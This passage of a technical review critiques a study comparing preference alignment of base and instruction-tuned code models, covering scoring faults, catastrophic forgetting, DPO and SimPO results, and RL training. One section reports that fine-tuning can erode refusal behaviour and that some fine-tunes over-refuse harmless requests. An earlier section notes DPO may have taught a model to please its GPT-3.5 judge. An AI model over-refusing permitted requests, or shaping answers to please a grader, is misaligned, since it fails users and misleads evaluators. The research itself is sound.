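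A fault in the prompt or the answer format would explain the contrast, though nothing published confirms it. In HumanEval, the model continues a half-written function, and the testing software joins the two parts. If the model's part begins with the wrong indentation or extra text, the program fails even when its logic is right. In MBPP, the model writes the entire function from a description, so the software doesn't have to join two parts. EvalPerf shows a similar pattern. DeepSeek-Coder-7B's base model solved 71 percent of MBPP but scored 6.4 percent on EvalPerf, where its instruction-tuned version scored 72.7 percent.

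The testing software can also use the wrong kind of prompt. Sivapiran and Uddin ran several of their tests with EvalPlus, which has different prompts for base and chat models. In some common setups, it selects the prompt by checking whether the model has a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's text from the model's. According to its documentation, a base model with such a template will be tested as a chat model unless the user sets a flag. Sivapiran and Uddin don't report whether they set it.

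Base models are particularly easy to score incorrectly. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating their reasoning, points out that they are trained to produce plausible text, not correct answers. In one of its examples, a base model continues a multiple-choice question with a wrong answer and then explains why that answer is wrong, as a textbook might. A program that reads only the first letter would mark this as a failure of reasoning.

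Scoring faults can also create large false gains from training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer. This penalised models that gave the right answer and then discussed the other options, producing a false lead of 29.8 percentage points for a fine-tuned model. The paper recommends scoring the requested answer format first and reporting how often it was missing.

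This problem is fairly common. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved reasoning. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), they found no improvement, because the papers had significantly under-reported the models' scores before training.

The Llama base model still scored 0.05 on CODAL after SFT on tens of thousands of instructions with responses. That should be enough training to teach a model to give some kind of answer, which suggests that base models don't fail only because they haven't learned to answer requests. Perhaps the test prompt differed from the training prompt, or the responses didn't end properly and the judge received unusable text. Reading 20 of the raw responses would probably show the cause.

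Until someone does that, the CODAL scores can't show which route produces better code. The low base scores may still matter to a team that would use the same prompts, because unreadable responses are useless to users. But a prompt or format fault is much easier to fix than a lack of ability.

### CodeLlama's supposed incompatibility

The instruction-tuned CodeLlama model is another odd case, since BoNBoN lowered its CODAL score from an already low 0.60 to 0.37. Sivapiran and Uddin suggest "fundamental incompatibilities" between the model's architecture and the alignment methods.

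*CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported very different results for the same model. The model scored 6.00 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, ten times its score in the later study. A misplaced decimal point doesn't explain the difference, because the scores for individual dimensions don't all differ by a factor of ten. On efficiency, the model scored 6.16 in the earlier study and 0.40 in the later one.

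After SFT and DPO, CodeLlama-Instruct's score rose from 6.00 to 7.36, and its HumanEval score rose from 37.9 to 43.1 percent, so the architecture is compatible with these methods. However, Weyssow and colleagues used better teacher models. GPT-4 generated their SFT responses, and their 9,500 preference pairs came from 14 models. Their result shows that CodeLlama-Instruct can improve by learning from stronger models, but not that it would improve by learning from its own programs.

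The same paper gives reasons to be careful with GPT-3.5 as a judge. Adding DPO after SFT raised the score from 6.51 to 7.36 when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but only from 5.84 to 5.85 when GPT-4 was. GPT-3.5 had also chosen the preferred responses in the training data, so DPO may have taught the model to match GPT-3.5's preferences more than to write good code. On HumanEval+, GPT-3.5 gave similar ratings to programs that passed the tests and programs that failed, while GPT-4 clearly preferred the ones that passed.

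Sivapiran and Uddin chose GPT-3.5 as the judge after comparing three models with human ratings on 200 problems. It agreed with the human ratings 85 percent of the time, but they counted ratings up to three points apart, such as a 4 and a 7, as agreement. When they allowed only one point of difference, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.38, still the best of the three. A noisy judge can give a useful average over 500 problems if its errors go in both directions, but adding problems won't correct a consistent bias, such as one toward long explanations.

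These concerns apply less to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 1.11-point gain than to the base models' scores, because the Instruct model's starting score is in a normal range and both training methods raised it by more than one point. A second judge would still be worthwhile.

### Figures that disagree

Several of the paper's summary numbers conflict. In their main findings, Sivapiran and Uddin report that alignment improved instruction-tuned models in 51 percent of cases on functional tasks. In one of their 20 numbered observations, they report net improvements in 15.8 percent of cases, with 47.4 percent getting worse and 36.8 percent staying flat. These three percentages match 3, 9 and 7 cases out of 19, but Sivapiran and Uddin don't explain which 19 cases these were or how much a score had to change to count.

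Recounting from the published scores gives a third answer. Each model has 12 functional scores (HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP, MBPP+, EvalPerf and EvoEval's seven categories), so five models and two methods give 120 comparisons per route.

| Route | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained-to-aligned | 71 (59%) | 10 (8%) | 39 (33%) |
| Finetuned-to-aligned | 37 (31%) | 16 (13%) | 67 (56%) |

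This count treats a change of one problem the same as a change of 20, and the comparisons overlap because some benchmarks share problems. It still supports the general finding that base models improve more often. Scores on the finetuned-to-aligned route fell nearly twice as often as they rose, which makes that route look worse than the 51 percent figure in the main findings does.

In another observation, the paper reports that base models improve by 42.3 percent on average and that instruction-tuned models show "limited improvements", but it gives 42.3 percent for both. One of the two figures must be a mistake. Elsewhere, the paper gives average improvements on functional tasks of 28.8 percent for base models and 4.9 percent for instruction-tuned ones, which fit its argument that base models gain more.

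The EvoEval results probably contain a copying error. For Llama-3-8B after BoNBoN, the base and instruction-tuned models have the same score in five of the seven categories. This is unlikely to be chance, especially as the base model started far behind in all five. The repeated scores are all within one point of the instruction-tuned model's results after DPO, so the base model's scores were probably overwritten.

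Two of the paper's headline gains, 94 percent on difficult problems and 35 percent on problems that involve tools, rely on that row. After DPO, the same base model improved by 24 percent on both. Removing the five doubtful entries from the recount above would lower the base models' share of improvements only slightly, to 57 percent.

The figures for severe failures also depend on what counts as severe. Sivapiran and Uddin give a catastrophic failure rate of 20 percent for instruction-tuned models and 0 percent for base models. But the 40 percent drop they call catastrophic in the introduction, a loss of two problems, happened to CodeLlama's base model. Either the rate for base models is above zero or the introduction needs a different example. With five models per route, a rate of 20 percent may mean just one model.

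### Which recommendations hold up

Sivapiran and Uddin recommend the pretrained-to-aligned route when the size of the improvement matters most, and the finetuned-to-aligned route when stable, high performance does. The first recommendation is of little use to a team that has to deploy a model. The second is a sensible default given the HumanEval results, but Llama and CodeLlama are both exceptions on MBPP. A quick test of the base and instruction-tuned models on the team's own task, before any alignment, would show whether the base model starts far behind. If it starts level, the pretrained-to-aligned route is worth trying.

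The advice to work on code quality before correctness has weaker support. Among the instruction-tuned models, only Llama gained more than 0.03 points on CODAL, and CodeLlama got worse. The base models' gains all start from scores so low that those scores may reflect unusable responses.

It is worth measuring a model before alignment, because a score near zero is a reason to read the model's outputs and check the prompt before giving up on it. Sivapiran and Uddin give a slightly different reason. They suggest a minimum pass@1 of about 0.10 and say that models far below it can't benefit, but CodeLlama's base model scored below that threshold on HumanEval and still gained 20 problems on MBPP.

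They also recommend concentrating on models that start out poorly aligned. This fits Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which improved from 5.42, and Qwen's instruction-tuned model, which started at 7.59 and didn't improve. But DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's instruction-tuned version started lower than both, at 3.35, and hardly changed. A low starting score is therefore not enough for a large gain, and the experiment has too few models to show what else is needed.

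The suggested pairings of model family and method (DPO for Llama, BoNBoN for DeepSeek) are based on small differences. On HumanEval, DPO beat BoNBoN by two problems for Llama's base model and by three for its instruction-tuned one. For DeepSeek's 7B base model, DPO did better than BoNBoN, contrary to the suggested pairing. Sivapiran and Uddin also advise testing the methods for each model and objective, which is better advice than the pairings.

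Their more useful finding is that a model whose score falls during SFT rarely recovers during preference tuning, with full recovery in only 25 percent of cases. On HumanEval, for example, four of the ten models got worse during SFT, and seven of the eight DPO and BoNBoN runs that followed ended below the original score. The other six models ended below their original scores in only three of 12 runs, all with instruction-tuned models. Checking scores after SFT takes little effort and can avoid a wasted preference-tuning stage.

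A drop in score during SFT shouldn't automatically end training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 5.42 to 5.15 on CODAL during SFT, then reached 6.53 after DPO, the largest gain in points in the quality experiment. A drop is a good reason to check which abilities got worse, and perhaps to try a gentler SFT stage before continuing.

The recommendations to use several benchmarks and to track them throughout training are the best supported. CodeLlama's base model lost two problems on HumanEval but gained 20 on MBPP, so either benchmark alone would have been misleading. Sivapiran and Uddin also call for stronger safeguards when aligning instruction-tuned models, which makes sense because more than half of those models' functional scores fell. The simplest safeguard is to include the original instruction-tuned model in the final comparison and deploy it if the aligned version isn't better on what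 the team cares about.

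## Why further training can damage a tuned model

Further training lowered the instruction-tuned code models' scores more often than it raised them, while the base models mostly improved. Sivapiran and Uddin explain the difference with an idea from neuroscience and continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. A model needs plasticity to learn something new and stability to keep what it has learned. Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting.

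### The stability and plasticity argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The more readily a model changes in training, the more it learns and the more it forgets.
2. Base models change readily. Instruction tuning gives a model settled ways of responding, which makes it harder to change.
3. Alignment should therefore improve base models more.
4. It should also make them forget more, so an instruction-tuned model is the safer starting point.

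The experiment's results match the prediction about gains but not the one about safety. Sivapiran and Uddin write that base models "risk catastrophic forgetting", yet they report catastrophic failures only among instruction-tuned models. Those failures may reflect a single model, but the tuned models' functional scores also fell more often overall, which is hard to explain if those models are more stable.

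Plasticity is supposed to explain why base models gained more, but those larger gains are also the main evidence that base models are more plastic. An independent measure of plasticity would help, such as how far each model's outputs move under the same training.

Sivapiran and Uddin also say that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct "clearly demonstrates" the trade-off because its quality score barely changed. But a flat score doesn't show that a model is hard to change, and this one did change for the worse when they trained it for correctness. Its score on EvoEval's "subtle" problems fell from 84 percent to 77 after SFT, and was still only 78 after either preference method.

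The source cited for the claim that base models are plastic but unstable is a 2017 paper by Kirkpatrick and colleagues on forgetting in neural networks. That paper is older than instruction-tuned language models, so it can support the general trade-off between plasticity and stability, but not the claim about where base and tuned models fall on it.

The benchmarks also cover only code. A base model that improved at Python might also have lost general knowledge, and none of the tests would have detected it.

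### Less room to improve and more to lose

A simpler explanation needs no difference in plasticity. Suppose training pulls every model towards a level L that depends on the training data, and closes a fraction k of the distance:

score after = score before + k · (L − score before)

Suppose training moves a model's score a fraction k of the way toward a level L. A model that starts below L then improves and one that starts above it gets worse, even if k is the same for both. With k = 0.87 and L = 55.4 percent, this matches the published HumanEval scores for Llama-3-8B after DPO, where the base model rises from 37.2 to 53.0 and the instruction-tuned model falls from 61.0 to 56.1. The match doesn't confirm the explanation, because two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two results, but it shows that models that change equally readily could still appear to differ in kind.

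A low L is plausible, since base models may have written the training programs for both routes. But this explanation doesn't account for the result from DeepSeek-Coder-7B, whose base model started far behind and still got slightly worse on HumanEval after DPO.

A base model and a tuned model with about the same starting score would help separate the two explanations. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) came close to this comparison in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained models on five tasks in a row: simplifying text, writing empathetic replies, asking questions about a passage, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. They then tested general abilities that none of the tasks taught. The table shows scores before the first task and after the last for two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models.

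| Model | Domain knowledge | Reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (base) | 29.4 → 24.8 | 52.8 → 47.8 | 38.3 → 31.6 |
| BLOOMZ (tuned) | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |
| LLaMA (base) | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca (tuned) | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |

LLaMA and Alpaca started within about three points of each other, and Alpaca, the tuned model, kept much more of its performance. This supports the view that tuned models are more stable. BLOOMZ started well ahead of BLOOM and lost more on all three measures, which Luo and colleagues attribute to its higher starting score. They give the same reason for larger versions of BLOOMZ losing more than smaller ones. On domain knowledge, the 1.1-billion-parameter version fell from 27.2 to 23.8 and the 7.1-billion one from 33.1 to 25.6. Most of these questions have four options, so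 guessing gives about 25 percent, and the larger model started further above that level.

Alpaca's advantage may be partly due to the prompts. Luo and colleagues began every training example with a standard introduction ("Below is an instruction that describes a task..."), which Alpaca had already seen in its instruction tuning. LLaMA had to learn the format along with the first task, and its performance dropped a lot during that task. Alpaca might have retained less of its ability if the format had been unfamiliar.

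Both explanations therefore have some support, and both can be true. For a team choosing a checkpoint, it matters more that both tuned models, including BLOOMZ, which had lost more, finished ahead of their base models on every measure.

### Whether SFT on preference data prevents forgetting

Sivapiran and Uddin consider the risk of running SFT again on an instruction-tuned model. They cite Luo and colleagues for the claim that SFT on preference data "alleviates rather than induces forgetting", and say their own results confirm it.

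Luo and colleagues used no preference data. Their main finding is that ordinary supervised training caused forgetting in every model they tested. General instruction data reduced the forgetting, either in an earlier round of tuning, as with Alpaca, or mixed into the new training. LLaMA's score on one group of knowledge questions fell from 34.7 to 26.8 percent after training on the task data alone, but only to 30 percent when they added 10,000 of Alpaca's general instructions, which prevented about 40 percent of the loss. The chosen responses in a set of code preferences are much narrower than Alpaca's instructions, and nothing in the 2023 experiments suggests that they would have the same effect.

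The code experiment doesn't confirm the claim either. The published functional scores changed as follows after SFT, before any preference tuning.

| Starting point | Scores raised by SFT | Unchanged | Scores lowered by SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 38 | 2 | 20 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 20 | 7 | 33 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct accounts for 11 of the 33 drops in score and got worse on every measure but one. The other four tuned models were roughly even, with 20 scores up and 22 down. SFT on a team's preferred responses therefore isn't always harmful to a tuned model, but a team can't rely on it to prevent damage. There is better evidence for mixing in general instructions.

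### How forgetting happens

A lower score after training can mean that the model has lost a skill or that it no longer uses the skill when the prompt calls for it. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued for the second possibility in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023). In their account, a model first infers which task a prompt represents and then carries it out, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to infer a task it was fine-tuned on, even when the prompt calls for a different one. Sivapiran and Uddin cite the paper for one such case, in which instruction tuning suppresses a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

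When a prompt lists three product names with made-up codes, then a fourth name without one, a base model is likely to continue the pattern. An instruction-tuned model may treat the list as a request for information and describe the products, even though it may still be able to work out the missing code. If a clearer prompt restores the model's score, more training is probably the wrong remedy.

Other losses do seem to come from damage to the weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of instruction tuning to checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. The base model kept improving as pretraining went on, but after tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion,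 and about 2 percent worse on standard reasoning and knowledge tests. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as one pretrained on half as much text.

They then looked for the cause in much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary web text. The same noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile. Later, the growing fragility can outweigh the improvement, so the fine-tuned model gets worse even though the base model is getting better.

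Springer and colleagues did not see this problem in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. In OLMo-1B, the problem began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. If this ratio is what matters, which nobody has established, Llama-3-8B is closer to OLMo-1B than to the 7-billion-parameter model.

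These experiments compare only base checkpoints, so they can't show that a tuned model is more fragile than its own base model. The two share the same pretraining, and post-training adds very little text. The result could help explain why alignment damages some model families more than others. It also complicates the idea that base models are easy to adapt, since they differ a lot from one another.

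Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Along a single direction, the loss at distance d from the minimum is about ½λd², where λ is the sharpness. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance as follows:

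d → (1 − ηλ) · d

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if the sharpness λ is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Training can't settle anywhere sharper than 20 with a learning rate of 0.1, or sharper than 200 with a rate of 0.01. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle into sharper regions. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by the same distance d, a model that is ten times sharper loses ten times as much of its original performance. Real language models are trained with more complicated optimizers, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved this simple picture applies to them.

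The learning rate used for fine-tuning also affects how much a model forgets. Rofin and colleagues trained four base models of about 1 billion parameters on instruction data at a range of learning rates and tested their general abilities during training. SFT reduced those abilities in every model. Among runs that had reached the same training loss, and so had learned the new data equally well, those with higher learning rates had forgotten more.

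The cause seems to be that large steps are less efficient. As a step gets longer, the model's internal representations turn steadily further from their original directions, but each increase in length adds less to the reduction in training loss. In an invented example, a small step reduces the loss by 0.10 and turns the representations by 1 degree, while a step twice as long reduces the loss by 0.16 and turns them by 2 degrees. Reducing the loss by 0.80 would then take eight small steps, which turn the representations by 8 degrees in total, or five large steps, which turn them by 10 degrees.

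This weakens the first step of the stability and plasticity argument. Models forget more as they learn more, but how much they forget for a given amount of learning depends on the training settings as well as the checkpoint. A team whose tuned model gets worse should try a lower learning rate before concluding that the model can't be aligned further.

### SFT and DPO from different starting points

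The training method also affects which starting point gets worse. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) compares SFT and DPO on LLaMA-1 and on Vicuna, an instruction-tuned model built from it. Both models are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments used five random seeds per setting and trained with LoRA and QLoRA, which add a small set of weights and train only those.

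SFT generally made Vicuna worse and LLaMA-1 better. DPO improved Vicuna, particularly at following instructions, but made LLaMA-1 worse. After QLoRA training on pairs chosen for helpfulness, LLaMA-1's answers beat GPT-4's 4.0 percent of the time with SFT and 2.9 percent with DPO, while Vicuna's beat GPT-4's 8.8 percent of the time with SFT and 11.9 percent with DPO. Training with LoRA gave the same ordering.

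The paper also gives scores for Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version before training, and the table shows how those scores changed after training on pairs chosen for harmlessness. MMLU tests knowledge, BIG-Bench Hard tests reasoning, and the last measure is a classifier's rating of replies to prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Higher is better for all three.

| Model | Measure | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
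|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | MMLU | 59.0 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 39.5 | 40.9 | 40.2 |
| | Toxicity rating | 1.26 | 1.86 | −3.70 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 53.5 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 38.5 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| | Toxicity rating | 1.27 | 1.98 | 3.52 |

SFT made the instruction-tuned model's replies less toxic but lowered its score on each ability test by almost two points. DPO improved the toxicity rating more and lowered the ability scores less. DPO left the base model's knowledge and reasoning intact but made its toxicity rating much worse, even though the training data were supposed to improve it.

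The data influence which ability suffers. With harmlessness pairs from a different dataset, DPO raised the base model's toxicity rating to 3.20 but cut its reasoning score from 39.5 to 14.9. Many of the preferred responses in that dataset are refusals, so the model may have learned to avoid answering altogether. Conflicting preferences can also damage a model. DPO on either helpfulness or harmlessness alone improved the tuned model's toxicity rating, but DPO on a mixture of the two lowered it to −0.03. A team that adds its own preferences to a developer's could create a similar conflict.

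The paper attributes the base model's trouble to DPO using the model itself as a kind of reward model, since an untuned model is a poor one. A simpler possibility is that both the preferred and the rejected response became less likely, which the DPO loss allows. A base model has had no SFT to make either response likely to begin with.

Sivapiran and Uddin ran SFT before DPO on both base and tuned models, the order the 2024 paper recommends for base models. Llama's base model improved at both stages, gaining 16 HumanEval problems from SFT and 10 from DPO. The tuned Llama model followed the older pattern on code quality, where SFT hurt and DPO helped. On HumanEval, however, it lost five problems during SFT and three more during DPO. A reasonable first guess is therefore that DPO suits tuned models, but this won't hold for every skill.

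### Variation between runs

A single training run can give a misleading picture of how much a model forgets. In *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)*, Patil, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of OLMo-2-7B on 50 million tokens of mathematical and biomedical text in three runs with different random seeds, then measured the average change on four general benchmarks.

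| Run | Change in average score, in points |
|---|---|
| First seed | −1.50 |
| Second seed | −8.22 |
| Third seed | −8.86 |

A team that ran a single seed would have reported mild forgetting with the first seed and severe damage with the third. The variation is sometimes smaller. Falcon3-7B-Base lost 2.56 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and LoRA training on OLMo-2-7B was similarly consistent, with an average loss of 2.69. When Patil and colleagues trained only the last few layers of OLMo-2-7B, its benchmark average rose by 0.94, so where the weights change seems to matter as well as how much they change.

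The OLMo and Falcon checkpoints are base models. The third model, Qwen3-8B, is probably tuned, since its name lacks "Base". It lost the least, 0.46 points on average, but Patil and colleagues trained it on different text, scientific papers from a range of fields, so the comparison doesn't show that tuned models are more stable. All three models also learned from raw documents instead of responses or preferences.

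The OLMo result still matters for the code experiment, where many differences between the routes are only a few points. If alignment runs vary half as much as those three did, some gains would become losses with another seed, and some losses would become gains. Three runs per route would be a sensible minimum for a team that can afford them.

### Loss of safety behaviour

Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests through training, so further training can undo this. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning an aligned model on ordinary, harmless data could make it comply with harmful requests more often. A team can therefore weaken a model's safeguards without intending to, and a test of coding ability won't reveal the change.

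Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured how far this has happened in published models. They compared public fine-tunes from the Llama-3.2-1B family with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 15 benchmarks. The table shows the difference in points from the Instruct model for the base model and for five fine-tunes with ordinary or specialist uses. Negative numbers are worse than the Instruct model. "Harmful requests" and "cyber misuse" measure how safely a model responds, and "harmless requests" measures how readily it answers questions there is no reason to refuse.

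| Model | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (base) | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| APIGen-FC (function calling) | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (function calling) | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct (code) | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (general assistant) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
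| CyberXP_Agent (cybersecurity) | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |

Four of the five fine-tunes responded less safely to harmful requests, by 1 to 6 points, and the fifth responded more safely. The average loss across the five is 1.1 points. Han and Takahashi report an average of 4.9 for the whole family, but that figure includes the base model and a model whose makers had deliberately weakened its refusals, so it overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

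General ability fell more than safety did, and more consistently. Every model lost some, by an average of 9.7 points. At least in this group, further training was more likely to damage a model's knowledge and reasoning than its refusals. The code model also answered many more harmless requests than the Instruct model, so its lower safety score may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse less.

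These are very small models, and Han and Takahashi chose them from well-documented public releases, so the averages don't describe fine-tunes in general. In a second family, built on Qwen3-1.7B, they found that safety didn't fall on average, and the models' main fault was refusing too many harmless requests.

A base model has no refusal training to lose, but a team that starts from one has to teach it to refuse. In the first row of the table, Llama's base model scored 17.5 points lower than the Instruct model on harmful requests and 34.5 points lower on cyber misuse. To close that gap, the team has to train on examples of refusals and also of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse both.

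The Mistral results suggest starting harmlessness training with SFT. With the same data, SFT made the base model's replies less toxic, while DPO alone made them much more toxic. The tuned model improved under either method, so a second round of alignment can also strengthen safety behaviour if the data cover it.

Sivapiran and Uddin trained and tested their models only on code, so their results don't show which starting point makes a model safer to deploy. A team using either one can check for damage by running a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests on the downloaded checkpoint and again after each stage of training.

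## How the task changes the better starting point

In Sivapiran and Uddin's survey, 24 of 30 practitioners said that the task influences which model they start from. Sivapiran and Uddin ran experiments only on code, where the instruction-tuned model usually did better. Other experiments suggest that the tuned model is also the safer choice for general chat preferences, and that either model can do better when training rewards correct answers. They also suggest that a base model makes more sense when a team wants to add a language or field the model barely knows. Several of these comparisons changed more than the starting point, so some are weaker evidence about which model to choose than their scores suggest.

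### General chat preferences

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on chat preferences from both starting points. These models are old by now, and the main aim was to test a new training method, SimPO, against DPO and others. SimPO drops DPO's reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π_θ(y | x)

L_SimPO = −E [ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ ) ]

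Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred response has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and the rejected one has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −20. The preferred response has the lower total but the higher average per token, −0.8 against −1.0. With β = 2, its reward is higher by 0.4, which is below a margin of 0.5, so training continues to widen the gap between the two rewards.

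The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers and corrects for length. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 harder technical requests with those of an older GPT-4 and does not correct for length. GPT-4 Turbo judged both.

| Starting point | AlpacaEval 2: before | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: before | DPO | SimPO |
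|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 |

With the same method, the instruct model always scored higher than the base model. After SimPO, the Llama base model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 255 percent and the instruct model's by 72 percent, but the base model still ended with half the instruct model's score. Measured in points, the instruct models gained more on AlpacaEval 2 and the base models gained more on Arena-Hard, for both model families and both methods. These results don't support a general rule that base models learn more from preference data.

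An aligned base model sometimes beat the instruct model as released. After SimPO, Mistral's base model scored higher than the released instruct model on both benchmarks, and Llama's scored about one point higher on Arena-Hard. A team that can't use the instruct model can get a comparable chat model by aligning the base model.

The runs differ in at least two ways besides the starting point. The base models first went through SFT on UltraChat, a public set of about 200,000 conversations, and their "before" scores in the table were measured after that stage. The instruct models had been through their makers' own tuning on unreleased data.

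The preference pairs differ too. For the base models, Meng and colleagues used the existing responses in a public dataset, UltraFeedback. For the instruct models, they kept the prompts but had each model write five new responses, then used a small ranking model to pick the best and the worst. Training the instruct models on their own responses probably helped, and a stronger ranking model improved the results significantly. Meng and colleagues attribute the instruct models' lead to both better SFT and better preference data.

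SimPO uses no reference model, so comparing it with DPO partly tests where the lead comes from. In DPO, a weak starting model also serves as a weak reference, which could hold a base model back. If that were the main problem, the gap between the two starting points should be narrower with SimPO. For Llama, the gap on AlpacaEval 2 was about the same, at 22.1 points with DPO and 22.7 with SimPO, but on Arena-Hard it shrank from 16.7 to 10.4. The reference may explain some of the lead, but clearly not all of it.

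The constraint that keeps the model close to its reference is still worth tuning separately for each starting point. In the Mistral base setup, loosening it improved AlpacaEval 2 scores, and Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference has little benefit.

ORPO, one of the methods they tested, can train directly on preference pairs without a separate SFT stage, but it still worked better when it started from their SFT checkpoints than from the base models. This fits the older result for LLaMA-1, where DPO without SFT made the base model worse.

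Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare the two starting points more evenly in *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of three models to answer personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. The model first writes down what the person seems to want from the answer, such as help weighing the options or working out why they are unhappy, and then uses this to write its answer. Because there is no single correct answer, a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scores each answer against a list of points that matter to that person, and reinforcement learning trains the model to raise that score. All six models trained on the same questions for the same number of steps, with five of their own attempts per question to learn from.

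The scores below are out of 100. "Prompt only" means that the untrained model received an instruction to consider the person's intent.

| Model | Prompt only: base | Prompt only: tuned | After SFT: base | After SFT: tuned | After RL: base | After RL: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9 | 39.8 | 41.9 | 40.9 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 54.1 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 54.0 | 57.5 | 57.9 |
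| Mistral-Small-24B | 54.6 | 52.7 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 |

After reinforcement learning (RL), the scores from the base and instruction-tuned starting points differed by less than 2 percent in each model family. The base model scored higher in two of the three families, and perhaps in all three, because another table in the same paper lists 58.5 for Gemma's base model. The two tables differ by a single digit in one category score, so one of them probably has a typo.

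The base models had scored slightly higher even before training, so this result does not show training closing a gap. One possible reason for their higher scores is that recent base models have already seen a good deal of instruction-like text. Another is that the judge checks whether an answer covers certain points, and a long, untidy answer can cover them all. The same judge also supplied the training reward, so the scores partly measure how well each model learned to write answers that the judge scores highly.

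The reward also differed slightly between starts. It includes a penalty for resembling a generic answer written by a frozen reference model, which was probably each model's own starting checkpoint. But this difference is much smaller than those in the 2024 experiment and is unlikely to hide a gap of 20 points.

The two studies suggest that the tuned model's large lead in chat comes more from its maker's training recipe than from any lasting advantage in learning preferences. For most teams, this is still a reason to choose the tuned model. Llama's base model scored 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT on 200,000 public conversations, while Meta's own tuned version scored 26.0.

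### Tasks with checkable answers

When a program can check the answer, a team can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This allows a cleaner comparison between base and instruction-tuned models, because both can train on the same questions with the same reward, each learning from its own attempts.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with the help of a search engine, rewarding them only when the final answer exactly matched the correct one. One question was where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A 7B base model trained this way searched for the perfume, found that it was Britney Spears's, searched for her birthplace and answered McComb, Mississippi. A model trained without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

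The instruct models started higher and improved faster, but both kinds of model reached a similar reward by the end of training. Jin and colleagues describe their final performance as very similar, though the test scores vary more than this suggests. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over seven question sets for two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO samples several responses to each question and compares each with the group's average.

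| Size | Algorithm | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | PPO | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| 3B | GRPO | 31.2 | 33.6 |
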